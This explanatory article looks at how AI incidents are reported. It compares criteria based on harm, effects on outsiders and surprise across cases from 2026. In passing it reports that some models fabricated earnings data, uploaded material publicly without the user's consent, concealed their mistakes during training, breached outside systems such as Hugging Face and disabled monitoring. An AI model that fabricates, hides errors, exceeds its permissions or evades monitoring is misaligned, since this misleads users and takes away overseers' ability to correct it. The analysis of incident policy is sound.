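The company published six incidents along with the new rules, the earliest from the previous October. One model could not get earnings data and made some up. Another uploaded material to a public website without asking the user. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal their mistakes. As described, none of the six caused an injury. Most would probably fall outside the state definition, so the policy covers much more than the law.

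It also lets OpenAI's own teams decide whether an event qualifies and which track it belongs on. The breach of Hugging Face would have gone on the track without a fixed deadline, since it involved a third party and needed a long investigation. The firmest deadlines therefore apply to the events that matter least to outsiders.

Readers also cannot tell how complete the published list is, because the public has no list of the 80 to compare it with. Subtracting 6 from 80 would not show how many were hidden, since OpenAI may define a loss of control differently from a disclosable incident.

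### Where to draw the line

The events of 2026 suggest three ways to distinguish an incident from a finding: the harm it did, whether it affected outsiders who had not agreed to the test, or whether it surprised the people running the test. The table applies all three to five cases.

| Event | Harm | Effect on outsiders | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red team gets dangerous instructions from a model under agreed rules | Finding | Finding | Usually a finding |
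| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | Incident only if the threshold is low | Incident | Disputed |
| Models breach real systems in Irregular's tests | Incident only if the threshold is low | Incident | Incident, because the testers thought the targets were simulated |
| Agents disable monitoring inside the developer's own systems | No incident | No incident | Incident |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt yet | No incident | No incident yet | Incident |

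A harm threshold is the easiest to apply and produces the fewest reports, but the reports come late. Officials will already know about an event with more than 50 casualties, while a near miss from which they could have learned how to prevent it does not have to be reported.

A reporting rule based on effects on outsiders works better for tests, because only the people and companies who agreed to a red-team exercise have accepted its risks. An investigator can also check effects on outsiders from logs, without inferring the model's goal. The rule needs a minimum level of seriousness, since a test agent that opens a public web page has technically reached an outside system. It also misses the last two cases in the table, where the danger is still inside the developer's systems or thieves have not yet used what they stole.

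Arnold and Llerena want reporting to focus on the events most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures. They accept that some kinds of event will become less important to report once people understand them well.

But there is no agreement on who has to be surprised, and descriptions of the same week's events differ. Arnold and Llerena found it hard to imagine that OpenAI had expected its agents to escape. One of METR's investigators, giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot, and OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot". Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his complaint.

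A company's incentives would make the dispute worse. If surprise triggered a duty to report, the company could avoid the duty by saying that it had expected something of the kind. In a negligence lawsuit, it would want to say the opposite. Engineers may also get used to incidents and find the eightieth loss of control unremarkable, although 80 are more worrying than one.

A single law can use these tests for different purposes. If an event seriously affected outsiders, the company could have to publish a short notice within days, saying what happened but not how. It could have to report surprising internal events, including disabled monitoring and stolen weights, to officials in confidence. The amount of harm could determine how fast the company has to report and whether independent investigators get involved. This resembles METR's proposal to log everything and investigate the worst events,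 and Arnold and Llerena's view that light reporting duties can cover many more events than demanding ones.

Under such a rule, Google would have had to announce Gemini's breaches within days of learning about them in late July, and officials might have noticed by August that the four cases shared a supplier. But they would have needed the power to ask follow-up questions, because California's form requires a date, a reason and a short description, and a company could provide all three without mentioning Irregular.
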